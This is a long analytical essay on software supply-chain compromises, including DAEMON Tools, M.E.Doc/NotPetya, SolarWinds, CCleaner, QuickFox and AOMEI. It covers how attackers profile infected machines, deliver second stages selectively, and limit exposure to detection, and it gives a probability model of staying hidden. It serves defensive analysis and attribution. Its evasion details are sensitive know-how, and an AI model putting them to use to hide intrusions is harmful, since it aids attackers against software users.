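Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* (2026) points out that the United States bans Kaspersky's software and several other Western countries restrict its use by public bodies. The attackers could have chosen machines in those countries that Kaspersky never saw, so a dozen is a minimum. Russia's prominence among the victims may partly reflect where Kaspersky's customers are.

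Kaspersky concluded with high confidence that the attackers used the profiles to choose targets, because so few machines received the second stage. As with NetSarang, a low count alone is weak evidence of selection, and the kind of machine chosen is better evidence. Only about 10% of the affected systems belonged to organisations, but all of the dozen that received the second stage did. If the attackers had picked 12 machines at random, the chance that all of them belonged to organisations would have been 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. Several of the machines may have belonged to the same organisation, but even with four independent choices, one for each sector Kaspersky names, the chance would be one in 10,000.

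However, the attackers did not choose every machine that belonged to an organisation. These made up ten per cent of several thousand machines, or several hundred, and the attackers sent most of them only the information collector. They must have had a narrower criterion, or too little time to deal with the rest. The command server's records might show the criterion, but nobody has published them.

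### Typing errors in the delivery commands

Kaspersky found spelling mistakes in two of the commands the attackers used to deliver the small backdoor. One misspelled "cipher" as "chiper" in a file name. The other saved a file as "crypto.dll" but then tried to run "rypto.dll", so the backdoor could not start. Kaspersky took the errors as a likely sign that someone had deployed the backdoor by hand.

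The missing letter is a stronger clue than the misspelling "chiper". The command uses "chiper" both when saving the file and when opening it, so the misspelling by itself would have caused no error and could have gone unnoticed in an automated script. The missing letter made a command try to run a file under the wrong name, which would have failed the first time anyone tested it. The attackers also used differently worded commands to deliver the same backdoor, as one would expect if someone was writing them along the way.

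Techzine's *Popular Daemon Tools utility exploited in supply chain attack* (2026) states as fact that the attackers deployed these tools manually, while Kaspersky calls this only "likely". Even if a person typed the commands, a script might have produced a shortlist of machines that the operators then attacked one at a time.

With thousands of profiles coming in, some automatic sorting would have made sense. Home computers seldom belong to a network domain, so discarding every profile without one would have removed most of the machines owned by individuals. That would have left a few hundred profiles from Kaspersky's customers, plus an unknown number from other people, which one person could have read in a few days. Most plausibly, a person made the final choice, perhaps after a program had removed the profiles that were clearly of no interest.

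Kaspersky's dozen includes machines to which the attackers tried to deliver the backdoor. Because deliveries could fail, as this command did, the backdoor may have run on fewer machines. A failed delivery is still a sign that the attackers had chosen the machine. The command with the missing letter had no step to delete the downloaded file, so the file could have remained on the disk as evidence.

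### Finding targets that were not on any list

The ASUS attackers could find only computers whose MAC addresses they already had. Profiling also lets attackers discover valuable machines they didn't know they could reach.

If an engineer at Brandvold Optics, the fictional lens maker, installed DAEMON Tools Lite, the collector would report the company's domain even if the group had never heard of the company. Lens-design software in the same profile would suggest that this computer was worth entering.

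Profiling can also correct a bad guess about where the valuable machines are. A group looking for lens drawings might expect to find them at Brandvold's headquarters, but the profiles could show that the only infected machine with design software was at a supplier. Attackers with a fixed list of targets would skip the supplier without learning anything about it.

It isn't clear whether any of the dozen real victims were discoveries of this kind. The attackers may have started with a list of organisations and waited to see which were infected, or combined the two methods, as the CCleaner operators seem to have done when they changed their list during the attack.

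This flexibility exposes the attackers more, because each extra machine that runs a collector is another place where someone may notice it. The ASUS malware contacted no server from machines that weren't on its list, and Kaspersky took about seven months to find it. The DAEMON Tools attackers had to send their collector to thousands of machines they would never use, and Kaspersky found the attack in about four weeks. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so exposure may not fully explain the difference in detection time.

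### The vendor's response

DAEMON Tools says it learned of the attack at about 07:00 GMT on 5 May and, within 12 hours, had removed the affected files and released a clean version, 12.6. Help Net Security reports that the DAEMON Tools website was still distributing the malicious installers when Kaspersky published its findings that day.

The company said that the attack affected only the free version of DAEMON Tools Lite. The Record's *Hackers compromise Daemon Tools in global supply-chain attack, researchers say* quotes the company as saying it was not yet "in a position to confirm any impact" on paying customers. In its blog post, the company was firmer and told users of the paid versions that they could continue as usual, although it was still investigating the root cause and had not fully explained how the attackers got in.

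The blog post calls the affected version 12.5.1, while Kaspersky lists builds 12.5.0.2421 through 12.5.0.2434. An administrator searching a software inventory should look for both forms.

DAEMON Tools advised affected users to uninstall the program, run a full antivirus scan and install version 12.6. This advice is reasonable for a home user whose computer received only the collector, but less suitable for an organisation, where a second stage could remain after the program was replaced, as with CCleaner. Kucherin told The Hacker News that organisations should isolate machines with DAEMON Tools installed and check the rest of their networks for signs of intrusion.

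Neither set of advice can remove the profiles the attackers already have, including those of organisations they passed over in April. The attackers could use the network domains to choose targets in a later attack, or the MAC addresses to build a list like the one in the ASUS malware.

### Espionage or extortion

In May, Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to any known group. It found Chinese text in the information collector and inferred that the attackers spoke Chinese, although someone else could have planted the text. It also left open whether their aim was spying or "big game hunting", which means extorting money from large organisations, usually by encrypting their files.

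The victims' sectors don't show whether the attackers were spies or extortionists. Government and scientific organisations are more typical targets for spies, a retailer is a more natural target for extortion, and a manufacturer could interest either. Both kinds of attacker have reason to profile machines first, to find victims with useful information or the means to pay.

Microsoft's *NeedyMantis* (2026), published on 28 September, describes a malware framework that intruders use to keep long-term access to networks they have entered. Microsoft found the framework by following technical traces from the DAEMON Tools attack, according to IntelFusions' *China-linked hackers hide backdoor inside trusted apps* (2026). Microsoft has confirmed that Storm-3069, its name for the group behind that attack, uses NeedyMantis.

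SC Media's *NeedyMantis malware used for long-term network access* describes the new name as temporary. Microsoft uses temporary names to track activity until it has high confidence about who the attackers are or where they come from. Microsoft associates the NeedyMantis activity with attackers operating from China, partly because the targets fit Chinese interests, but has not attributed it to the Chinese state.

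Since at least October 2025, intruders have used NeedyMantis against telecommunications companies, universities, medical nonprofits, intergovernmental organisations and government contractors. Most of these are more obvious targets for espionage than for extortion, and malware built for long-term access also suits espionage better. But IntelFusions notes that Microsoft has seen NeedyMantis outside Storm-3069's campaign, so another group may have attacked some of these victims.

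The connection between NeedyMantis and the victims of the DAEMON Tools attack is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Warns NeedyMantis Malware Enables Persistent Network Access* reports that Microsoft found no evidence that attackers distributed NeedyMantis through a supply-chain compromise, though Microsoft considers such a compromise one possible way to gain the access needed to install it. Storm-3069 could have used the malware against entirely different organisations. Espionage is now the more likely motive for the DAEMON Tools attack, mainly because of what the same group seems to have done elsewhere.

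## M.E.Doc, 2017: the same kind of access used against everyone

On 27 June 2017, attackers used a backdoor in Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, malware that disabled computers at more than 2,000 Ukrainian companies and then spread abroad. Like the malware in DAEMON Tools, the backdoor sent its operators information identifying the machine's owner and then waited for commands, so they could have picked out a dozen victims. Instead, they attacked every infected machine that contacted the update server that day.

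M.E.Doc, made by Intellect Service, is software that businesses use to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017), 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it, as did multinational companies with operations in Ukraine.

### A backdoor that collected registration numbers

Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official registration number, the EDRPOU number. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) reports that the attackers added code to the part of M.E.Doc that checks for updates. The code collected all the registration numbers stored in the program, along with usernames and passwords for email accounts and proxies, the servers through which many offices reach the internet.

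The backdoor used M.E.Doc's official update server as its command server. It sent its reports there in cookies, small pieces of text attached to web requests, so an administrator would have seen only traffic to a familiar vendor. Cisco Talos found that the backdoor checked for commands every two minutes. The server's reply could make it run a command, copy a file from the machine or install another program.

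A registration number identifies a victim more precisely than the network domains that the CCleaner attackers used, because it belongs to a single legal entity. *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), the US indictment of six Russian officers, alleges that the operators found the names of some organisations by looking up their numbers on a website hosted on M.E.Doc's update server. The method was less exact when one copy of M.E.Doc handled the accounts of several organisations. An accountant's computer would have reported the numbers of all the accountant's clients, even though the clients' networks were elsewhere.

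### Three backdoored updates with clean ones in between

ESET examined every M.E.Doc update released in 2017 and found the backdoor in three of them.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | First backdoored update |
| 24 April to 10 May | Four clean updates |
| 15 May | Second backdoored update |
| 17 May | Clean update, the first of seven up to 21 June |
| 18 May | Attackers release XData, an earlier piece of ransomware |
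| 22 June | Third backdoored update |
| 27 June | Attackers release NotPetya |

The indictment dates the third backdoored update to about 21 June. Both the indictment and ESET say that the attackers had access to M.E.Doc's source code.

The attackers apparently did not control M.E.Doc's release schedule. The XData ransomware infected few machines, and ESET hypothesizes that the clean update of 17 May took the attackers by surprise. By the time they released XData a day later, most customers had installed the update and no longer had the backdoor. In June the attackers waited five days, and no clean update came out before they released their malware.

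A customer who installed every update promptly would therefore have had the backdoor for about ten days in April, two in May and five in June. That gave the attackers enough time to install longer-lasting malware on machines that interested them. ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017) reports that the attackers used M.E.Doc's update system to deliver at least one other backdoor, and speculates that they quietly sent malicious updates to high-value targets. But ESET did not say how many machines received that backdoor or who owned them, so the evidence of earlier selective use is weak.

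### Three hours on 27 June

Cisco Talos sent specialists to Ukraine two days after the attack, and M.E.Doc gave them its server logs. At 8:57 UTC on 27 June, someone logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen credentials. By 9:12 the server was forwarding update traffic to a machine in France that the attackers controlled. Infected computers that requested commands received NotPetya. At 12:33 the attackers restored the update server's original settings, and that evening someone wiped the French server. Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those hours.

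NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to decrypt the files. After reaching one computer, it spread through the local network by stealing passwords and exploiting flaws in Windows. ESET found that the malware crossed borders through private connections between foreign companies and their branches or partners in Ukraine.

NotPetya reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another infected organisation's network. The indictment says the hospitals lost access for about a week to systems used in cardiology, radiology and surgery. Once malware spreads by itself, choosing the first machines carefully no longer limits who is harmed. The operators could have used a registration number to target a single Ukrainian company and still have reached a hospital in Pennsylvania, if a chain of connected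 networks linked the two.

It is unclear whether the attackers wanted the damage abroad. ESET thought the attackers had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread, and the malware used its best-known Windows exploit only against addresses on the local network. But the indictment alleges that they designed it to reach connected networks and that two of the officers celebrated afterwards with others. Both accounts could be true if the attackers expected some spread beyond Ukraine, but much less than occurred.

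### What the attack cost

According to the indictment, NotPetya cost FedEx, whose subsidiary TNT Express was infected, about $400 million and a large US drug maker more than $500 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. These three companies alone lost about $1.2 billion.

The Moscow Times (2018) estimated the damage from the whole attack at $900 million, which must be too low. The White House's "billions of dollars", quoted in Reuters' *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), fits the companies' losses better. NetSec.news cites an estimate of more than $10 billion. That is possible, but it depends on losses at many other victims, and losses in Ukraine are especially hard to estimate.

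Axios also reports ESET's finding that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting computers, because it sees infections on its customers' machines, not their financial accounts. If the figure did refer to money, the $1.2 billion lost by three foreign companies would be at most a fifth of the total, making the total at least $6 billion.

### The attribution to Russian military intelligence

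Within days, ESET attributed the attack to TeleBots, a group that had already carried out destructive attacks in Ukraine. On 15 February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military, citing a National Cyber Security Centre assessment that the military was "almost certainly responsible" (UK Foreign Office, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*). The White House followed within hours, and Australia made a similar accusation (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*). Russia's embassy in London replied that the British charge was "not backed by any evidence" (TASS, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*, 2018).

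The governments later became more specific. In July 2020 the EU imposed sanctions on Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency (CERT-EU, 2020). That October a US grand jury indicted six of the unit's officers and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The charges are only accusations (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). Even so, the attribution is better supported than any in the earlier cases, because a security company and several governments reached compatible conclusions and prosecutors named individuals and described what each allegedly did.

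### Selectivity as a decision the operators can reverse

If the attackers in the invented screenshot-tool case had changed their criteria, the student's computer in Lyon could have received the second stage too. A machine that attackers pass over is safe from the second stage only as long as they don't change their minds.

Attackers can also act on a new decision very quickly. At M.E.Doc, traffic to the French server began only 15 minutes after the intruder logged in, and the infected machines were checking for commands every two minutes. A company that had found the backdoor on 26 June, seen no further malware and put off removing it until the end of the week would have acted too late.

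The M.E.Doc operators may never have been selective, since ESET could only speculate about their earlier targets. A clearer example of attackers switching from selective to indiscriminate targeting, though not a supply-chain compromise, is the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. In *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*, Alperovitch and Ward (2021) write that it probably began as limited espionage. When the Chinese attackers learned that Microsoft was about to fix the flaws they were using, they scanned almost the whole internet and broke into every vulnerable server they could find.

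Attackers usually spare most machines to avoid discovery. They have little reason to do so if they are about to lose their access anyway, as the Exchange attackers were, or if they now want to cause destruction, which everyone will notice. Cisco Talos offered another possible explanation for M.E.Doc, judging with moderate confidence that the attackers would not have given up access to so many businesses unless they had, or could easily get, similar access to the networks that mattered most to them.

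### Is selective use a form of restraint?

Some security experts argue that governments should treat selective operations more leniently than indiscriminate ones. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, start from the assumption that states will go on spying through computer networks whatever anyone says. They want the United States, Russia and China to agree on how to do it with less harm to bystanders. Their proposals include:

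- testing tools before use
- choosing targets carefully and sending the second stage only to them
- giving self-spreading malware clear limits and a way to stop it
- preventing criminals from taking over a backdoor

Their usual example of restraint is the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian spies disabled most of their own backdoors without using them.

NotPetya falls well short of these standards. The attackers had a backdoor that could read each organisation's registration number, yet the indictment doesn't mention NotPetya checking whose computer it was on before encrypting it. The backdoor was also poorly protected against outsiders. The key that encrypted its commands was the numbers 0 to 23 in sequence, so anyone else who gained control of the update server and studied the code could have used the backdoor.

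Alperovitch and Ward also argue that if the United States punished careful espionage as harshly as reckless attacks, its adversaries would have less reason to be careful. They point out that US intelligence has done much the same thing. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970, and for decades the United States read foreign governments' messages through weaknesses built into the company's encryption machines. A US demand that others give up such methods would therefore not be very credible.

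Compromising a trusted update harms even the customers whom the attackers ignore. After the M.E.Doc attack, ESET advised all the program's users to change their email and proxy passwords. It also warned that it could not rule out other backdoors in an installation of about 1.5 gigabytes. Cisco Talos told organisations with ties to Ukraine to put software like M.E.Doc on a separate part of their networks and monitor it more closely. This work would have been necessary even if the operators had never released NotPetya, because the backdoor had already collected passwords and customers could not tell what else it had done.

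Rebuilding can also be expensive. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs, according to *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack* (Paganini, 2018). It had to because its machines were ruined, but a cautious company might reinstall a smaller number only because it couldn't prove they were clean.

Customers who distrust updates after such an attack and put them off also delay security fixes. If ESET's hypothesis is right, an ordinary M.E.Doc update in May 2017 protected most customers from XData by removing the backdoor. Anyone who had stopped updating after 15 May would have kept the backdoor.

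Despite these costs, selective attacks are less bad than indiscriminate ones. Changing passwords is a nuisance, but Heritage Valley's doctors lost access to patients' records. Selective use is harder to call "restraint" when the operators leave unused backdoors in place, because they can still change their minds. If they disable a backdoor, they need another malicious update to get back in. Even then, they may be acting out of self-interest. Alperovitch and Ward think the SolarWinds attackers were probably trying to avoid detection, and attackers with that motive will hold back only while secrecy is useful.

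### The UN norm on supply-chain integrity

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of these norms, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of the products they buy, and should try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions.

The norm makes no exception for selective use. The CCleaner backdoor, for example, was a hidden function even on machines that never received the second stage, so the norm supports the view that the harm begins with the tampered update. But "reasonable steps" is vague, and the text mainly covers what states should do to protect supply chains. A government could therefore endorse the norm and still claim that it doesn't forbid a particular spying operation.

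Adams and colleagues consider broad norms against supply-chain attacks technically ambiguous and sometimes impossible to enforce. They expect narrower agreements, such as a ban on indiscriminate targeting, to have a better chance because every state gains from them. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) notes that the United States and the EU also want to curb indiscriminate targeting and backdoors that third parties can use.

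The response to NotPetya suggests that enforcement is difficult even when an attack is plainly indiscriminate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) reports that the United States was the only government to say there would be consequences when it and others blamed Russia in February 2018. The EU's sanctions and the US indictment came more than two years later.

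## What the cases share and where they differ

The attackers in the earlier cases, except the M.E.Doc operators, seem to have entered far fewer machines than they could have. Being selective protected their best tools more than it protected the attacks, because investigators usually found the first stage, which the attackers had sent to everyone. Two more attacks, on users of SolarWinds and QuickFox, help show how far this holds.

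### SolarWinds and QuickFox

Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent out updates to Orion, its network-monitoring program, that contained a backdoor called SUNBURST. In a joint statement with the FBI, CISA (2021) counted about 18,000 affected customers and said the attackers had followed up on "a much smaller number". SolarWinds' chief executive later estimated that number at fewer than 100, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The attackers sorted their victims through DNS replies. SUNBURST reported the name of the organisation's internal network domain, and the attackers' server answered with an IP address whose range served as an instruction. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* explains that the default answer kept the backdoor reporting and meant the operators had not yet decided whether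 the organisation interested them. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* describes how an answer in one of three other ranges moved the backdoor to its next stage, where it would accept a new command server.

QuickFox is a service that Chinese students and expatriates use to reach games and video sites in China from abroad. In July or August 2025, attackers added two lines to a file that its Windows program loads at startup. These lines fetched a malicious script from a web address resembling QuickFox's own. CyberInsider's *QuickFox VPN installers were trojanized with malware for a year* reports that the security company Fortinet examined the script and found that it stopped if Steam, a games shop, was running. Otherwise, it installed a backdoor only if it found at least one program from a list associated with business or technical work. The list included Visual Studio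 Code, database clients, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram and NetSarang's Xshell.

The QuickFox attackers therefore chose a product with a particular kind of user, then selected among the machines running it. Two students with the same version could be treated differently because one was writing code and the other was playing a game. But the attackers were choosing types of user rather than particular people or employers, and their filter was loose. Someone could pass it by having Telegram open, while a developer who had left Steam running would have been excluded. TechRadar's *Hackers caught hijacking this Chinese Windows VPN's installers to spread malware* calls the campaign "highly targeted", which is too strong for such a loose filter.

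The attackers may have narrowed their targets a second time among the machines that passed, since the backdoor could load further plug-ins. Fortinet saw no extensive follow-on activity on the systems it examined, and the precise targets are not known from the evidence.

### The cases side by side

The table counts time undetected from the first malicious release, not from the break-in at the vendor, which could come months earlier.

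| Case | Machines reached | Machines chosen | Where selection happened | Time undetected | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSarang, 2017 | Perhaps 100,000 in China alone | At least 1 | Command server, by sending a key | Under 3 weeks | A financial institution's staff, from odd DNS lookups that Kaspersky then traced |
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Unknown | Every infected machine that asked for commands on 27 June | No selection that day | About 10 weeks | ESET and Cisco Talos, after NotPetya struck |
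| CCleaner, 2017 | 1.65 million | 40 | Command server | 4 weeks | Morphisec and Talos, through customers' security software |
| ASUS, 2018 | At least 57,000, perhaps a million | Over 600 addresses listed, deliveries unknown | First stage, by MAC address | About 7 months | Kaspersky |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 organisations | Fewer than 100 organisations | Command server, through DNS replies | About 9 months | FireEye, a security company that was itself a target |
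| NoxPlayer, 2020–21 | Apparently only those chosen | At least 5 | Delivery | Over 4 months | ESET, which found victims among its customers |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Apparently only those chosen | At least a dozen or so | Delivery | Over 4 months | Security experts, who reported redirected traffic |
| QuickFox, 2025–26 | Unknown | Unknown | First stage, by running programs | About a year | Fortinet, from modified installers |
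| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | Several thousand among Kaspersky's customers | About a dozen among Kaspersky's customers | Command server, probably by a person | 4 weeks | Kaspersky, from telemetry |

The vendor did not discover the attack in any of these cases. Such attacks are hard for a vendor to detect. A program that attackers altered before signing looks like any other release, and if the attackers choose their victims at delivery, the vendor's own test machines will receive the genuine file.

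Three of the four attacks that selected targets at the command server were discovered within about four weeks. Those that selected targets at delivery or in the first stage lasted four months to a year. This is probably because a command server can select only from machines that report to it, and anyone watching the network can see those reports. SolarWinds is an exception. Its backdoor also reported from every customer where it could reach the internet, but nobody noticed for nine months. Nine cases are too few to tell how much of the difference is luck.

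The selection rates are even harder to compare. CCleaner's rate of one in 41,000 is per machine, whereas SolarWinds' rate of at most about one in 180 is per organisation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reported that the security company Symantec had found the backdoor on more than 2,000 computers belonging to over 100 customers, or about 20 computers each. The SolarWinds figure of 18,000 also overstates the number of working infections because, as The Record explains, many customers downloaded the update without installing it, or installed it on networks from which the backdoor couldn't reach its server.

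### Why operators select

According to Avast, the CCleaner server seemed to need a lot of manual maintenance, and its operators logged in 100 times to run an operation that chose 40 machines. If examining one machine by hand took a working day, the 1.65 million that reported to the server would have kept one person busy for about 6,600 years. A shortage of staff explains why operators explore few machines themselves, but it doesn't explain why they withhold the second stage from the rest, since a script could copy files from all of them without anyone's help.

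Attackers withhold second-stage malware from most victims partly to protect it. Once a security company has a copy, it can update its products to recognise the malware on other machines, including those the group has entered in other operations. The DAEMON Tools attackers, for example, are known to have used their most capable tool at only one institution.

This protection often works. Investigators have not recovered the ASUS attackers' second stage or the CCleaner attackers' third, so they know very little about the purpose of either attack, even though they learned a great deal about the attacks themselves.

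The Notepad++ attackers had less reason to protect their malware, since for much of the attack they installed Cobalt Strike Beacon, which many other intruders use. Kaspersky thought they targeted few victims and changed their malware each month to keep their access to the update system. Such access is valuable because turning a break-in into a tampered release can take months, as it did at Piriform.

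### How much secrecy a small number buys

Suppose each activation independently has the same probability p of being noticed and exposing the attack. Then the attack stays secret through n activations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and the operators activate 40 machines, that probability is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If they activated all 1.65 million CCleaner machines at the same p, it would be practically zero. Even if p were one in a million, it would be only about 19%.

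When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of times someone notices the operators. This is 0.4 for 40 activations at 1%, and 1.65 for 1.65 million activations at one in a million. To activate all 1.65 million machines at the same risk as the 40, the operators would need a second stage that people noticed on only about one machine in four million.

The chances are not independent, because machines in one company share a security team. Counting CCleaner's 12 victim companies instead of the 40 machines gives 0.99¹², or about 89%.

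However, p is probably higher at a large company than on a home computer, because companies pay people to look for intrusions. With a 5% chance of discovery at each company, the attack would have only a 54% chance of staying secret. Operators accept this risk, which they could reduce by activating home computers instead, because companies have what they want. The higher the risk per victim, the more operators gain by keeping the number of victims small.

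The calculation also leaves out the first stage, which is a more serious problem. Let q be the chance that someone notices the first stage on one machine and exposes the attack, and N the number of machines that run it. The operation stays secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q)ᴺ. If N is 1.65 million and q is one in a million, the operators would have had a 19% chance of staying hidden even if they had activated no machines. Activating 40 machines, with p at 1%, lowers that to about 13%.

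One discovery per million infected machines is a reasonable guess for CCleaner. Morphisec and Talos independently discovered the first stage within about a month, and that rate would produce close to two discoveries among 1.65 million machines. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they suggest that the CCleaner operators had little to gain by cutting their second-stage victims from 40 to 20, because the risk of discovery came mainly from the machines they had not selected.

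### What gave the attacks away

Most of the discoveries fit this account. The suspicious DNS lookups from NetSarang's software came from its first stage. Kaspersky must have found the ASUS attack through the first stage too, because it never obtained the second. Fortinet was studying QuickFox's modified installers. DAEMON Tools is less clear, since Kaspersky has said only that it noticed the attack in telemetry. However, the collector was on thousands of Kaspersky customers' machines, and the backdoor was on about a dozen. Choosing fewer victims for the second stage would probably not have hidden any of these attacks.

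At SolarWinds, the choice of a victim may have mattered more. Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* records that FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December 2020. *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* (Hjelmvik, 2021) notes that FireEye was also one of the organisations the attackers had tried to enter with it. The first stage had been running at thousands of organisations since the spring without anyone exposing it. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) explains that it was hard to spot because it was part of a signed Orion plug-in and lay dormant at first. A company that investigates intrusions for a living is about the riskiest target an attacker could pick, so using a single value of p for every victim is a considerable simplification.

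When attackers select targets at delivery, the machines they pass over never run the first stage. This reduces the number of machines where the attack could be discovered from all potential recipients (N) to the selected targets (n). With a dozen victims and a 1% chance of discovery for each, the attack would have about an 89% chance of staying secret.

Yet investigators discovered both the NoxPlayer and Notepad++ attacks, although they know of only five victims in the first and about a dozen in the second. There may have been many more victims, or p may be well above 1% for people attackers have reason to single out. Both attacks lasted over four months, so choosing targets at delivery may have delayed discovery.

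Part of the delay arises because defenders can notice something odd on a machine without tracing it to the vendor. A defender who suspects an update will usually download it again and examine it, but the new copy may be clean if the server sends malicious files only to certain people. Kaspersky's products blocked the malicious Notepad++ updates as they arrived, but the attack continued for months.

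A recent attack on AOMEI, a maker of backup software, had the same effect without selecting particular victims. Between April and July 2026, the attackers altered files on AOMEI's servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) says the group's investigators had never seen such short windows in a supply-chain compromise. If each copy of a program checked for updates once a day at a random time, a ten-minute window would reach about one copy in 144.

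Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) describes how hard this made the attack to trace. On 28 May, ManageEngine's security software recorded AOMEI's program installing a remote-control tool on two unrelated customers' machines in different countries. A customer reported the problem on 7 June. When ManageEngine fetched the same files from AOMEI's servers, they were clean. AOMEI first suggested that someone had altered the files on their way to the customers. ManageEngine then monitored the servers continuously and, on 16 July, caught them serving a malicious version for a few minutes. Even then, AOMEI's initial review found no evidence of a breach.

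Help Net Security reports that the AOMEI attackers tried to infect every machine that contacted the servers during a window, and Google's researchers called the choice of victims opportunistic. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, ManageEngine's report (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026), calls the bursts "highly targeted", but that describes only their timing. The malware did stop on machines in China, machines whose location it couldn't determine and machines with certain security products. These checks look like ways to avoid trouble, and they would not have helped the attackers find valuable victims.

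### What the evidence leaves out

Several of the counts in the table each cover only one security company's customers, so they can miss the second stage. Symantec found SUNBURST at more than 100 of its customers and, in the first days after the disclosure, no sign that the attackers had gone further at any of them. If the attackers had picked 100 of SolarWinds' 18,000 affected customers at random, there is about a 57% chance that they would have picked none of 100 Symantec customers, so Symantec's finding was compatible with 100 serious intrusions elsewhere. The same caution applies to Kaspersky's count of a dozen machines in the DAEMON Tools attack.

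Early totals can also be too high. Initial reports said the SolarWinds attackers had breached more than 250 organisations, but the US government later counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021). SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes the investigation behind the company's own estimate, fewer than 100 customers, as five months of sifting through terabytes of data. The government's total may be higher because it includes organisations the attackers entered another way. Avast's early estimate for CCleaner was also far too high.

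Outsiders can sometimes check such figures. The SolarWinds operators sent their decisions in DNS replies, which some organisations archive. By late January 2021, Hjelmvik had identified 23 targeted organisations with help from these archives and from victims who had come forward. If the final total was about 100, he had found roughly a quarter. No comparable archive exists for the ASUS attack, because its first stage compared addresses inside the machine.

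The first reports of an attack may miss whole stages as well as victims. In late 2026, attackers tampered with the installers of two Windows utilities, Q-Dir and DesktopOK. The Korean security company AhnLab described the altered installers and a backdoor written in Python. About a week later, Microsoft reported a different backdoor, with its own command servers, which the operators had installed on only some of the infected machines (ThreatRoundup, *The Q-Dir Supply Chain Hack Left a Second Backdoor Behind*, 2026). Microsoft's report, *Unpacking the SoftwareOK attack chain* (Jomadkar, Patil and colleagues, 2026), does not identify the attackers. They may have chosen those machines because of who owned them, but the second backdoor would also be on only some machines if defenders had interrupted the attack partway through.

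Investigators also often know how many machines the attackers chose but not why. They haven't identified the owners of the MAC addresses targeted in the ASUS attack, or how the attackers selected the Notepad++ victims identified so far. A small number of victims could therefore reflect a precise list, a broad filter that few users happened to pass, or operators who worked slowly.

The largest gap in the public record is undiscovered operations. Suppose attackers carry out 100 mass infections and 100 attacks with selection at delivery, and investigators find 80 of the mass infections but only 10 of the others. A reader of the public record would wrongly conclude that attackers rarely select victims at delivery. The real discovery rates are unknown, but investigators almost certainly find a larger share of the mass infections.

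The table includes only attacks that were discovered, which affects its other columns too. An operation still running undetected has no entry under "time undetected", so the times recorded for the quieter methods are likely to be too short. The finding that the first stage usually leads to an attack's discovery is also partly a result of which attacks get discovered. It holds for the known cases and explains why mass infections are detected, but it provides little evidence of how often attackers succeed with narrower methods.

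A rise in reported cases could also come from either more attacks or better detection. Kaspersky listed four supply-chain compromises it had investigated between January and May 2026, involving eScan, Notepad++, CPU-Z and DAEMON Tools, and called this a surge. But the Notepad++ attack had taken place in 2025, so the number of investigations in a period can differ from the number of attacks.

### Does selectivity point to a state?

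Several of the most selective attacks have links to governments. The United States and others have officially attributed the SolarWinds attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (SecurityWeek). Weaker evidence links the CCleaner and Notepad++ attacks to Chinese espionage groups. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) attributes the 2023 compromise of 3CX, which makes business telephone software, to a North Korean espionage group. Kaspersky says the 3CX compromise took about as long to detect as the DAEMON Tools attack.

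But states also carry out indiscriminate attacks, so a government connection doesn't imply careful targeting. M.E.Doc is one example. Another is the 2026 compromise of axios, a free software component that many other programs depend on. Larsen, in *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, attributes it to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea and describes its impact as broad.

Criminals, too, can have good reasons to be selective. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and cryptocurrency thieves need victims who own cryptocurrency. Criminals also have limited staff and tools they want to keep secret. The QuickFox attackers looked for both cryptocurrency wallets and developers' tools, which could interest either a thief or a spy. Fortinet found strong technical similarities to the operations of a known group, Twill Typhoon, but did not formally attribute the attack. Google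 has not linked the AOMEI attackers to any country or known group.

How much an investigator should infer from selectivity depends on how common it is in state and criminal attacks, and on how many attacks each group carries out. Nobody has measured either. Suppose 80% of state attacks on software suppliers are selective, compared with 20% of criminal attacks. If states and criminals carried out equal numbers of attacks, a selective attack would have an 80% chance of being a state's work. If criminals carried out 90% of attacks, the chance would be 31%.

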